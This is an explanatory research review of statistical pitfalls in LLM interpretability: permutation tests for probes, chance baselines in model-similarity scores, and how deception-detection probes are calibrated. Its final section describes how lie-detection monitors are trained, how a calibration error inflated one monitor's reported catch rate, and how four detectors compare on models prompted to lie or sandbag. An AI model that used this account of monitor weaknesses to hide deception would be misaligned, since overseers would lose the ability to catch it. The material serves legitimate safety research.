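Refitting the probe for every shuffle can be slow. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a shortcut for probes fitted by least squares, whose predictions are the labels multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the activations. The researcher computes this matrix once, and each shuffle then needs just one multiplication. The shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression, which many probes use.

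### Knowledge and reasoning questions

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, applied a test of this kind to five models: OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 1.5 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and 27B, and Gemma 4 31B. Researchers often contrast knowledge benchmarks with reasoning benchmarks. If the two produce distinct and stable signatures in a model's activations, a monitor could use them to detect which kind of processing the model is doing.

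The main experiment used 100 questions from each of 16 MMLU subjects. Eight subjects, including anatomy, law and prehistory, counted as knowledge, and eight, including algebra, formal logic and physics, counted as reasoning. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt in three places in each layer: the output of the attention module (or whatever the model uses instead), the output of the MLP, and the residual stream. This gave 96 recording sites in each of the three smaller models, 192 in Qwen 27B and 180 in Gemma 4.

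At each site they compressed the activations, keeping 95% of the variance, and computed the mean-shift ratio

R = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (v₁ + v₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average vectors of the two groups and v₁ and v₀ are the total variances within them. R is 0 if the averages coincide, and 1 if the squared distance between them equals the summed variances. The first score for each model is its highest R at any site. The second is the performance of a linear probe at that site on subjects it was not trained on, measured by macro-F1, a relative of accuracy that gives both labels equal weight. Guessing gives about 0.5.

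### Sixteen subjects, not 1,600 questions

A permutation test is valid only if the shuffled labellings would be as likely as the real one when there is no real effect. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) call this requirement exchangeability in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*. Here, labels are assigned by subject, so all 100 anatomy questions have the same label. Shuffling the labels of individual questions would split the anatomy questions about evenly between the two labels, which the real labelling never does. A probe could then score well on the real labels just by recognising anatomy questions, but this would not help it with the shuffled labels. The real score would therefore be higher than nearly every shuffled score even if the two categories meant nothing.

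Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad demonstrated this on OLMo by splitting the 16 subjects alphabetically, a division that should have no meaning for the model. When they put questions from every subject in both the training and test data and shuffled individual questions, macro-F1 was 0.802 and p was 0.0001, the lowest possible with 9,999 shuffles. When they held out whole subjects and shuffled whole subjects, macro-F1 fell to 0.574 and p rose to 0.228.

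*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) lists the general error as inflating the units of analysis. Correcting it leaves far fewer possible rearrangements, because 16 subjects are shuffled instead of 1,600 questions. *Multi-level block permutation*, a paper on such restricted shuffles in brain imaging, describes some loss of power to detect real effects as unavoidable.

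With only 16 subjects, the researchers scored every possible labelling instead of sampling random shuffles. There are 16!/(8! × 8!) = 12,870 ways to label eight subjects "knowledge" and eight "reasoning". The p-value is the share of these labellings that score at least as high as the real one. The real labelling is already among them, so the researchers didn't need to add 1 to the counts. Swapping the two group names gives the same score, so every score occurs at least twice and the smallest possible p-value is 2/12,870, or 0.00016.

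The table gives both scores. The counts in the third column are calculated from the p-values.

| Model | Highest mean-shift ratio | Labellings at least as high | p | Probe macro-F1 | p for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.221 | 928 | 0.0721 | 0.781 | 0.00155 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.284 | 56 | 0.00435 | 0.804 | 0.00186 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.616 | 14 | 0.00109 | 0.805 | 0.00186 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.667 | 10 | 0.000777 | 0.796 | 0.00420 |
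| Gemma 4 31B | 0.499 | 186 | 0.0145 | 0.805 | 0.00404 |

For Qwen 27B, the p-value is 0.000777, from counting 10 of the 12,870 possible labellings. The ten are the real labelling, four others that score at least as high, and the mirror images of these five.

### Choosing the best site inside every shuffle

These p-values are selection-aware, which means that the researchers chose the best site again for every labelling. Suppose a model has two layers, and the real labels score 0.60 at the first and 0.70 at the second. One shuffle scores 0.74 at the first and 0.55 at the second. A researcher who picks the second layer and then shuffles only there will compare 0.70 with 0.55, which favours the real labels because only they are scored at their best layer. Choosing the best layer for the shuffle too changes the comparison to 0.70 with 0.74, and the shuffle scores higher.

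The size of this advantage is visible in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), which trained probes to predict whether four models would answer medical questions correctly. With shuffled labels, AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one case. A real score of 0.60 would look promising next to the first number and ordinary next to the second. (The paper's real scores, 0.71 to 0.77, were above both.)

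The same principle applies to any other step that uses the labels. In brain imaging, *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* repeats a processing step in every shuffle, so the step effectively becomes part of the score. Researchers can also avoid the problem by fixing a single score in advance, as *Excess Separability* does.

Taking the maximum over sites guards against false positives, but it can also hide a real signal. In OLMo, 90 of the 96 sites were individually significant after a correction for multiple tests, yet the highest ratio was not. These are far from 90 separate findings, because neighbouring layers hold much the same information. But Winkler and colleagues point out that the maximum works properly only if the score has a similar null distribution at every site. If random labellings produce much higher ratios at a few sites than elsewhere, those sites determine how high the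 real maximum has to be to be significant. This may have happened in OLMo, where the p-value was below 0.001 with each of three variants of the ratio that adjust for how the activations vary in different directions.

### What a shared 0.05 bar shows

Four of the five models have a significant mean-shift ratio at the 0.05 level. In each of these four, the real grouping separates the activations better than at least 95% of the possible groupings. Because the test compares groupings within each model, the 0.05 threshold allows the same rate of false findings in all five.

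The wording of the questions predicts the labels almost as well as the activations do, so passing the permutation test doesn't show that a model processes knowledge and reasoning differently. A probe of the same design given only the prompt text had a macro-F1 of 0.755. Using activations instead raised this by 0.017 to 0.070, but the improvement was not significant in any model (p = 0.177 to 0.440).

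OLMo's failure also doesn't show that it lacks the signal or differs from the other models. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example in the blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019). Two-sided p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 correspond to estimates 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If the estimates come from two identical experiments, the difference between them has a standard error √2 times as large as that of each estimate, so the difference is only (2.81 − 1.28)/√2 ≈ 1.1 standard errors from zero. Replications could easily differ by that much.

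The same calculation for OLMo and Qwen 27B, the two extremes, gives (3.36 − 1.80)/√2, which is also 1.1. This is only a rough guide, because the models answered the same questions and their scores aren't normally distributed. But the other results also give no reason to single out OLMo. It has the lowest p-value of the five on the probe. It also has the lowest, 0.0159, in a pilot that used the mean-shift ratio with five subjects per group from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Both Qwen models had 0.0317 in that pilot. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad don't claim that OLMo differs, and they keep their main comparisons within each model.

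Such a claim would need a test of the difference itself. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tests such a difference between two layers of one model. The researchers used each layer's activations to predict people's brain activity, computed the difference in accuracy between the layers for each person, and averaged these differences. They then reversed the sign of each person's difference at random and recomputed the average, 10,000 times, to see how large it could be by chance if the layers were interchangeable.

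To compare two models, a researcher could use the 16 subjects in place of the people. The researcher would subtract one probe's accuracy from the other's on each subject, then average the differences under all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of signs. If one model's probe did better on every subject, only two combinations would give an average at least as far from zero as the observed average, for a p-value of 0.00003. The test would be approximate because probes for different subjects share training data.

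### Correcting for five models

If none of the five models has a real effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance to at most 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.01. Gemma 4's p-value of 0.0145 is above this threshold.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee with less strict thresholds. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the first with 0.05/5, the second with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

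| Model | p | Bonferroni bar | Holm bar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.000777 | 0.01 | 0.01 | passes both |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.00109 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | passes both |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.00435 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | passes both |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0145 | 0.01 | 0.025 | passes Holm only |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.0721 | 0.01 | 0.05 | fails both |

To see why the looser bars are safe, suppose there is nothing to find in three of the five models. By the time Holm's method reaches the first of these three, it has passed at most two other models, so the bar is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three p-values is that low is at most 3 × 0.05/3, or 5%. This argument doesn't require the tests to be independent, which matters here because all five models saw the same questions. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) recommends Holm's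 method for comparing language systems on several datasets for this reason.

Any result that is significant under Bonferroni's correction is also significant under Holm's, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's except simplicity. The researcher has to choose the method and the significance level before seeing the results. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad set a significance level of 0.01 for each model in advance, so they count only three of the five mean-shift ratios as significant. The p-values for all five probe results stay below 0.01 even after Holm's correction.

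Dror and colleagues also describe a way to test how many cases show an effect without identifying which ones. To test for an effect in at least u of N cases, they multiply the u-th lowest p-value by N − u + 1. For at least four of the five models, this gives 2 × 0.0145 = 0.029, which is below 0.05. For all five, it gives OLMo's p-value of 0.0721, which is above 0.05.

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports an effect at a given depth only if it is significant and points in the same direction in all four models tested. This requirement makes false findings rare but misses many real effects. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the tests are independent, all four will detect it only 41% of the time.

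The number of tasks limits how many models a study can correct for. With five subjects per group, there are only 252 labellings, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/252 = 0.0079. With seven models, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0071, so no result could pass.

### A smaller p-value is not a larger effect

Gemma 4 has a much higher mean-shift ratio than Apertus, 0.499 compared with 0.284, but its p-value is also higher. The p-value depends on how often arbitrary groupings of the subjects reach the same ratio in the same model. About 1.4% of groupings reach 0.499 in Gemma 4, while only 0.4% reach 0.284 in Apertus. Similarly, in the probe results, OLMo has the lowest macro-F1 and also the lowest p-value.

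A p-value also stops falling once the real score exceeds every shuffled score. With 200 shuffles, that minimum is 1/201, whether the margin over the highest shuffled score is 0.01 or 0.3. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* (Motulsky, 2014) lists overemphasizing p-values at the expense of effect sizes as a common way investigators fool themselves.

The mean-shift ratio is a poor effect size for comparing models because, according to Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad, no single cut-off applies to every model. Macro-F1 is easier to compare because guessing gives about 0.5 in all five models, which score almost equally, from 0.781 to 0.805. The improvement over the prompt text is more informative than macro-F1 alone.

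Each effect size should be reported with the mean and spread of its null distribution. In Apertus, activations improved on the text by 0.070, the largest improvement among the five models. Random groupings gave an average improvement of 0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.064, so the real improvement was only 0.9 standard deviations above average. In Qwen 27B, which had the lowest p-value for the mean-shift ratio, the improvement was 0.017, or 0.2 standard deviations above average.

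These small improvements don't rule out a real difference between knowledge and reasoning, because the tests may not be sensitive enough to find one. The researchers added an artificial difference between two arbitrary groups of subjects to OLMo's activations, in each of ten random directions, then ran a version of the probe test that first removes what the wording predicts. The test detected none of the ten differences when they were two standard deviations in size, and five of the ten when they were four standard deviations.

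## Similarity between models: scores that rise with width and depth

The scores in the previous sections each describe one model. Researchers also score pairs of models by giving both the same inputs and measuring how similar their representations are. Even unrelated models score above zero on these measures, and their scores can rise with width and depth. Two large models may therefore look more alike than two small ones because of their size rather than what they have learned.

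### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their design and whether they learn from text or images. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and captions are like those shadows because both are partial records of the same world. If the hypothesis is right, models should represent the same things more similarly as they become more capable.

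To test this, they took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and recorded a vector for each input at every layer. Nobody knows in advance which layers should match, so they scored every pair of layers, one from each model, and reported the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores.

The main measure is mutual nearest neighbours. For each captioned image, it finds the 10 images with the closest vectors in the vision model and the 10 captions with the closest vectors in the language model. The score is the average share of items that appear on both lists. A photograph with two of its ten neighbours on both lists contributes 0.2 to that average.

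The other common measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, compares the whole geometry. Let X and Y be tables with one row per input and one column per dimension, after subtracting each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of vectors differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale. It counts every pair of inputs, including those that are far apart.

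Huh and colleagues found only "a very weak trend" with CKA. They preferred a neighbour-based measure, partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Their evidence for convergence therefore rests mainly on that measure, although other studies have reported convergence with measures like CKA.

### Chance similarity grows with width

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show why CKA isn't zero for unrelated models. Suppose that all activations are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The matrix C = XᵀY/(n−1) estimates the covariance between each dimension of one model and each dimension of the other. The true covariances are all zero, but with n inputs each estimate has an expected square of 1/(n−1). The matrix has d_x·d_y entries, where d_x and d_y are the two widths, so

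E‖C‖² = d_x·d_y/(n−1).

The errors don't cancel, because CKA squares them before adding them up.

The size of the denominator also matters. For Gaussian data of width d, the expected value of ‖XᵀX/(n−1)‖² is d + d(d+1)/(n−1). If both models have width d, dividing the expected values gives

CKA ≈ [d²/(n−1)] / [d + d(d+1)/(n−1)] = d/(n+d).

The neighbour measure has a much lower baseline. If the models are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one model has a k/(n−1) chance of also being a neighbour in the other, so the expected score is k/(n−1). This baseline doesn't depend on width, and the researcher chooses k. The table shows both baselines for 1,024 inputs and k = 10.

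| Width | Width divided by inputs | CKA of unrelated data | Neighbour score of unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

A rule that counts two layers as similar when their CKA reaches 0.7 would reject unrelated data at a width of 1,024 and accept it at 4,096.

Real activations usually have a lower baseline than this, because they vary much more in some directions than in others. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA after randomly re-pairing the inputs:

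√(p_A · p_B)/(n−1).

Here p is the participation ratio, which measures how many dimensions a representation effectively uses. It is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction, and it increases as the variation spreads out. If p is 20 in both models, the baseline for 1,024 inputs is 0.02, however wide the models are. For Gaussian data, this formula also gives d/(n+d).

Width still matters in practice. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of different widths from the same families on the same 1,024 images, and found that the CKA two models could reach by chance correlated with their total width at 0.88.

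Width can also inflate a real similarity. Random vectors in a very high-dimensional space are nearly all at right angles to each other and nearly equal in length, so the distances between them are almost the same, and any two such sets of points have almost the same geometry. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two Gaussian representations share part of their signal and the number of inputs stays fixed, CKA approaches 1 as the width increases, however small the shared part is.

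### More layers give more chances

Reporting the highest score over all layer pairs adds a second effect. With L_A and L_B layers, there are M = L_A·L_B pairs, and the expected maximum for unrelated models satisfies

E[max] ≤ μ + Cσ√(ln M),

where μ is the average chance score, σ is the size of its random fluctuations and C is a constant. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while a 24-layer and an 80-layer model have 1,920. The square root of the logarithm is only 23% larger in the second case. This is an upper limit, and the real increase is usually smaller because neighbouring layers have similar scores.

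The fluctuations are small with 1,024 inputs. Shi and colleagues calculate them for debiased CKA, which removes the chance baseline by leaving out each input's comparison with itself. Under random pairing, its standard deviation for n inputs is √(2/(n(n−3))), or about 0.0014 here. The highest of 2,000 independent normal values is typically 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, so taking the highest adds only about 0.005.

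With ordinary CKA, depth probably matters mainly because the baseline differs between layers, and a model with more layers is more likely to have one with a high baseline.

### Setting zero by shuffling the pairs

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together. For a vision model and a language model, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the similarity of every layer pair and keep the highest value, T.
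2. Shuffle the captions, so that each image is paired with a random one. Use the same shuffle in every layer of the language model.
3. Recompute the similarity of every layer pair and again keep the highest value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times, and let τ be the 95th percentile of all these maxima, including T.
5. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

Shuffling which caption goes with which image breaks the link between them but leaves each model's own geometry intact. This gives a matched null, a null distribution made with the same models, data, sample size and analysis steps as the real measurement. After calibration, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.5 if the threshold τ is 0.2, but only 0.2 if τ is 0.5. Perfect similarity stays at 1, and unrelated models score above zero at most 5% of the time.

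Using the same shuffle in every layer preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers, whose chance scores rise and fall together. Separate shuffles would make the layers' scores more independent, which would tend to raise their maximum and usually make τ too high.

Correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum isn't enough, because with 144 independent pairs, at least one would exceed its own 5% threshold by chance more than 99.9% of the time. Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers and found that the maximum of separately corrected CKA scores still increased with the number of layers, while the maximum corrected as a whole did not.

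In further tests on unrelated data, the corrected scores stayed at zero and the false-positive rate was at or below 5%. These tests used 128 to 4,096 inputs, widths of 128 to 2,048, and both Gaussian and heavy-tailed distributions. Comparing all the layers of two models with 200 shuffles takes a few seconds on one graphics card.

### The reanalysis of 204 model pairs

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original experiment with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). For each measure, they computed the correlation between a language model's capability, ranked by how well it predicts text, and its similarity to the vision models.

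| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (the formula above) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but found little evidence that they converge on a shared overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the original hypothesis because two models with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but the reverse isn't true.

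After the correction, all 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, mostly with a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. However, the tendency of CKA to rise with capability weakened.

Even that tendency persisted, with a correlation of 0.45. The remaining correlation also depends on the vision models. The RV coefficient, an older measure identical to linear CKA on centred data, fell from 0.92 to 0.31 on a subset of 48 pairs that used only the DINOv2 family. The 204 pairs involve only 12 language models, so they provide much less evidence about capability than 204 independent observations would.

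The correlation for the neighbour measure barely changed because the baseline is about 0.01 for every pair, so subtracting it lowers every score by nearly the same small amount. A shared threshold is therefore reasonable for this measure, as long as k and the number of inputs stay the same.

The same argument should apply to debiased CKA, whose baseline is zero for every layer pair. Shi and colleagues found that the correction changed its trend by at most 0.06 in each of four model families, which makes the fall from 0.65 to −0.01 hard to explain by chance similarity. The two analyses differ, however, because Shi and colleagues measured trends with size within each family, while Gröger and colleagues measured trends with capability across combined families.

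### A correction can remove a real trend

Shi and colleagues argue that the correction may have caused much of the fall in ordinary CKA. The threshold τ depends on the layer pair with the highest chance baseline, which may not be the pair where the two models are most similar.

Suppose a small language model has two layers. The first has a CKA of 0.40 with the vision model and a chance level of 0.10, and the second has a CKA of 0.25 and a chance level of 0.20. In a larger model, the first layer's CKA is 0.50 and its chance level is still 0.10. The second layer's CKA is 0.42 and its chance level is 0.40. The highest CKA rises from 0.40 to 0.50. After correction with the higher chance level in each model, it falls from (0.40 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.25 to (0.50 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.17, because the second layer's chance level has doubled. If the first layer were corrected by itself, its score would rise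 from 0.33 to 0.44.

The test covered four language-model families. The trend in the table is the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, τ closely followed the highest chance baseline. For the last three, Shi and colleagues predicted τ from each model's activations alone, before comparing any of the new models. After the correction, the trend remained in Pythia, where CKA rose by 0.024 with each doubling of size and τ rose by only 0.0063. When they chose a layer in advance, at either the middle or the end of the network, the correction didn't reverse the trend in any family.

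The LLaMA-1 result fits the explanation less well. Correcting each layer pair before taking the maximum should avoid the problem in the example above, and Shi and colleagues predicted that LLaMA-1 would keep its upward trend under this method. Instead, the trend reversed to −0.88, so a high baseline in some unrelated layer can't be the whole reason for the reversal. The evidence from this family is also weak, because with only three model sizes, no trend can have an exact p-value below 1/6.

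Gröger and colleagues' method remains a valid test of whether two models are more similar than chance in at least one layer pair. It is less reliable for measuring how much more similar they are, because τ can change with size for reasons unrelated to the layers that match. Shi and colleagues conclude that whether models converge in overall geometry remains an open question.

The trends also depend on how researchers treat unusually large activations. Huh and colleagues truncated values above the 95th percentile because of the outlier features that Dettmers and colleagues had found. With truncation, scores for the middle layers of BLOOMZ models rose with model size, with trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbours after subtracting the average shuffled score. When Shi and colleagues skipped the truncation and only scaled each vector to length 1, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. A low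 chance baseline does not prevent this reversal, since the neighbour score has one and its trend also reversed.

### How local the agreement is

An input's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of a collection of 1,024, so some of them may not be very similar to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the same 1,024 inputs but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. Between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score for k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections.

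Chance doesn't explain the fall, because the baseline was never more than about 0.01. In a larger collection, the closest match for a car might be a car in the same pose with the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car with the language model. When k was 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable. Likewise, among a million items, the link with capability disappeared for k = 10 and returned for k = 1%.

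Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the "local" agreement that survives correction is agreement on broad categories. Shi and colleagues agree that a fixed k tests finer distinctions in a larger collection, but found that the size of the effect depends on the models. As the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the typical score of vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Scores for pairs of language models that differed only in their random starting weights hardly changed. So a cut-off on the neighbour score applies only to a particular sample size, though it doesn't need adjusting for width.

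The trend may also have levelled off. Koepke and colleagues checked whether the original trend line held for newer language models that outperform the original study's strongest one on at least one benchmark. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the newer models' similarity to DINOv2 less accurately than their average similarity would have. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the line still had some predictive value.

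*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects from the opposite direction. It argues that CKA differs from the nearest-neighbour measure in two ways, because CKA covers the whole collection and compares distances, while the neighbour measure only records which items are close. To separate these two differences, the paper builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which connects all the inputs with the smallest possible total length of links, and measures the share of links that two trees have in common.

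They applied the shuffling correction to the same 204 pairs. The overlap between trees generally rose with capability, and its rank correlation with the neighbour score was 0.968. They took this as evidence that models also converge on a global pattern of relationships.

The two measures agree so closely partly because they count many of the same links. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links shared between the vision and language models. The other links also overlapped more than expected by chance in nearly all model pairs, but it is unclear whether this overlap increases with model size. Tree overlap is therefore weak evidence for global convergence.

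The evidence that models disagree about distances is stronger, but the test behind it may have had almost nothing to measure. Gröger and colleagues used CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel, which converts a distance r into a similarity of exp(−r²/2σ²), with σ = 0.1. The corrected scores were close to zero. According to Koepke and colleagues, an image and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2 have an average cosine similarity of 0.80 in the original collection. If all vectors have length 1, that corresponds to r² = 0.40 and a kernel similarity of about two in a billion, so even the closest images count as unrelated.

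You et al. used a more informative test, in which a shared neighbour counts for less if the two models place it at different distances. When a 10% difference in distance removed about 60% of a neighbour's weight, the corrected score fell to 39% of its original value. Some fall was inevitable, since any mismatch lowers the score. More importantly, the score also rose less with capability as the penalty for mismatched distances became stricter.

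### What a corrected score can't settle

Like the permutation tests of probes, this correction assumes that the data are exchangeable. That assumption can fail if the data come in groups, such as several photographs from one article, so Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that keep the groups intact.

The corrected score also depends on the chosen significance level. Setting zero at the 99th percentile gives slightly lower scores than setting it at the 95th, and setting it at the 90th gives slightly higher ones. Gröger and colleagues tried all three levels on linear CKA, CKA with a Gaussian kernel and nearest neighbours, and reached the same conclusions each time.

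A harder problem is that similarity has no natural scale. The correction sets chance at 0 and leaves a perfect match at 1, but it doesn't establish whether 0.2 is high. Huh and colleagues found a neighbour score that reached only 0.16, and left open whether this was strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

The scores are easier to interpret when compared with the agreement between two good models of the same kind. Koepke and colleagues made this comparison for images with long, detailed captions. The corrected CKA between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of that between vision models. On a measure that compares the full ranking of distances between inputs, the figure was only 51% to 58%. Longer captions made the two kinds of model more similar, as Huh and colleagues had also found, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250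 words.

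## Lie detection: a threshold set at a 1% false-positive rate

Shuffling can show whether a whole dataset contains an effect, but a detector that judges one response at a time needs real negative examples to set its threshold. Researchers usually collect responses they assume to be negative and set the threshold at a score that only a small share of them, often 1%, reach. This adapts the threshold to each model, but the false-positive rate in use will be 1% only if the new responses resemble those used for calibration.

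### A probe trained on instructions to deceive

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a threshold at a 1% false-positive rate in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a study from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They wanted to use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's activations to detect when it was being deceptive.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes training examples that each combine a simple factual statement with one of two instructions, beginning either "Pretend you are an honest person" or "Pretend you are a deceptive person". The researchers insert the statement as the model's reply, so the model processes the same words under both instructions. A logistic regression then learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The training leaves out the end of each statement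 to prevent the probe from learning which statements are true. For example, the probe is trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the next word, which could be "largest" or "smallest".

The probe reads layer 22 of 80 and scores each token in a response. The response's score is the mean of its token scores, so token scores of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.6 give 0.6. The test data included role-play, concealed insider trading and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* recalculated all nine published AUROC values from the scores Apollo Research released and got exactly the same results.

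Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses to instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They reported a true-positive rate of at least 96% at this threshold.

### The error in the calibration code

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to replicate this result at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They could reproduce the reported performance only by following the released code where it differed from the method described in the original paper.

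The method averages the token scores within each calibration response and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of these averages. The code instead took the 99th percentile of all token scores pooled across the responses, then applied that threshold to response averages. When Cooney and colleagues followed the method as described, the true-positive rate on the role-play data fell from 96% to 73.2%.

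The direction of this change is surprising, because averages usually vary less than the values that go into them. If token scores were independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the pooled threshold would be 2.33, while the averages of 100-token responses would have a 99th percentile of 0.23. The error would then have made the threshold far too strict, and correcting it would have raised the true-positive rate.

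Differences in length can produce the opposite result, because pooling gives long responses more weight. Suppose 97 of 100 ordinary responses have 200 tokens each, with no token scoring above 2, and the other three have five tokens each and average scores of 3, 4 and 5. The top 1% of the 19,415 tokens is about 194 tokens. The short responses contain only 15 tokens, so the pooled threshold is at most 2 and flags all three of them. A threshold of 5 would flag exactly one response in 100. The pooled threshold would catch a lie with an average score of 4, but a threshold of 5 would miss it. Cooney and colleagues don't say whether something like this happened.

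The corrected threshold gave a lower true-positive rate on the same scores, so it must have been higher than the original. The original threshold therefore probably flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses. The error doesn't affect the AUROC values.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the choice of threshold was unstable, and that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter the share of lies caught. They don't appear to have published a reply to the replication, although Cooney and colleagues thank one of them, Bilal Chughtai, for discussion and feedback.

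### Four detectors on 31 models

Cooney and colleagues then compared four detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

| Detector | What it uses | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations at the tokens of the response | Flags 1% of Alpaca responses |
| Did-You-Lie probe | The activation where the model answers yes or no to "did you lie?" | Flags 1% of Alpaca responses, after the same question |
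| Unrelated Questions | The model's probabilities of answering yes and no to 50 unrelated questions | Flags 1% of Alpaca responses |
| Reasoning judge | Another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the reasoning and the response and gives a grade from 0 to 10 | A grade of 8 for every model |

The researchers trained and calibrated the first three detectors separately for each model. For the judge, they used the same threshold for all models, which they chose by judgement instead of tuning it on data.

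The test used trivia questions that the model could answer correctly when asked neutrally. Sixty-four system prompts encouraged honesty, and another 64 gave the model a reason to lie, such as pressure or a role to play. This produced about 5,000 responses. Cooney and colleagues chose settings such as the layer using a smaller, similar set with different prompts and questions. Examples of prompted lying therefore influenced the detectors' design, although the thresholds came from Alpaca alone.

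The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest responses. A detector that flags everything, flags nothing or guesses at random scores 0.5. If the false-positive rate is actually 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.84 means the detector catches 69% of lies.

All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across the detectors. The table shows eight of the models.

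| Model | Capability index | Apollo | Did-You-Lie | Unrelated Questions | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| GLM-5.1 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
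| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
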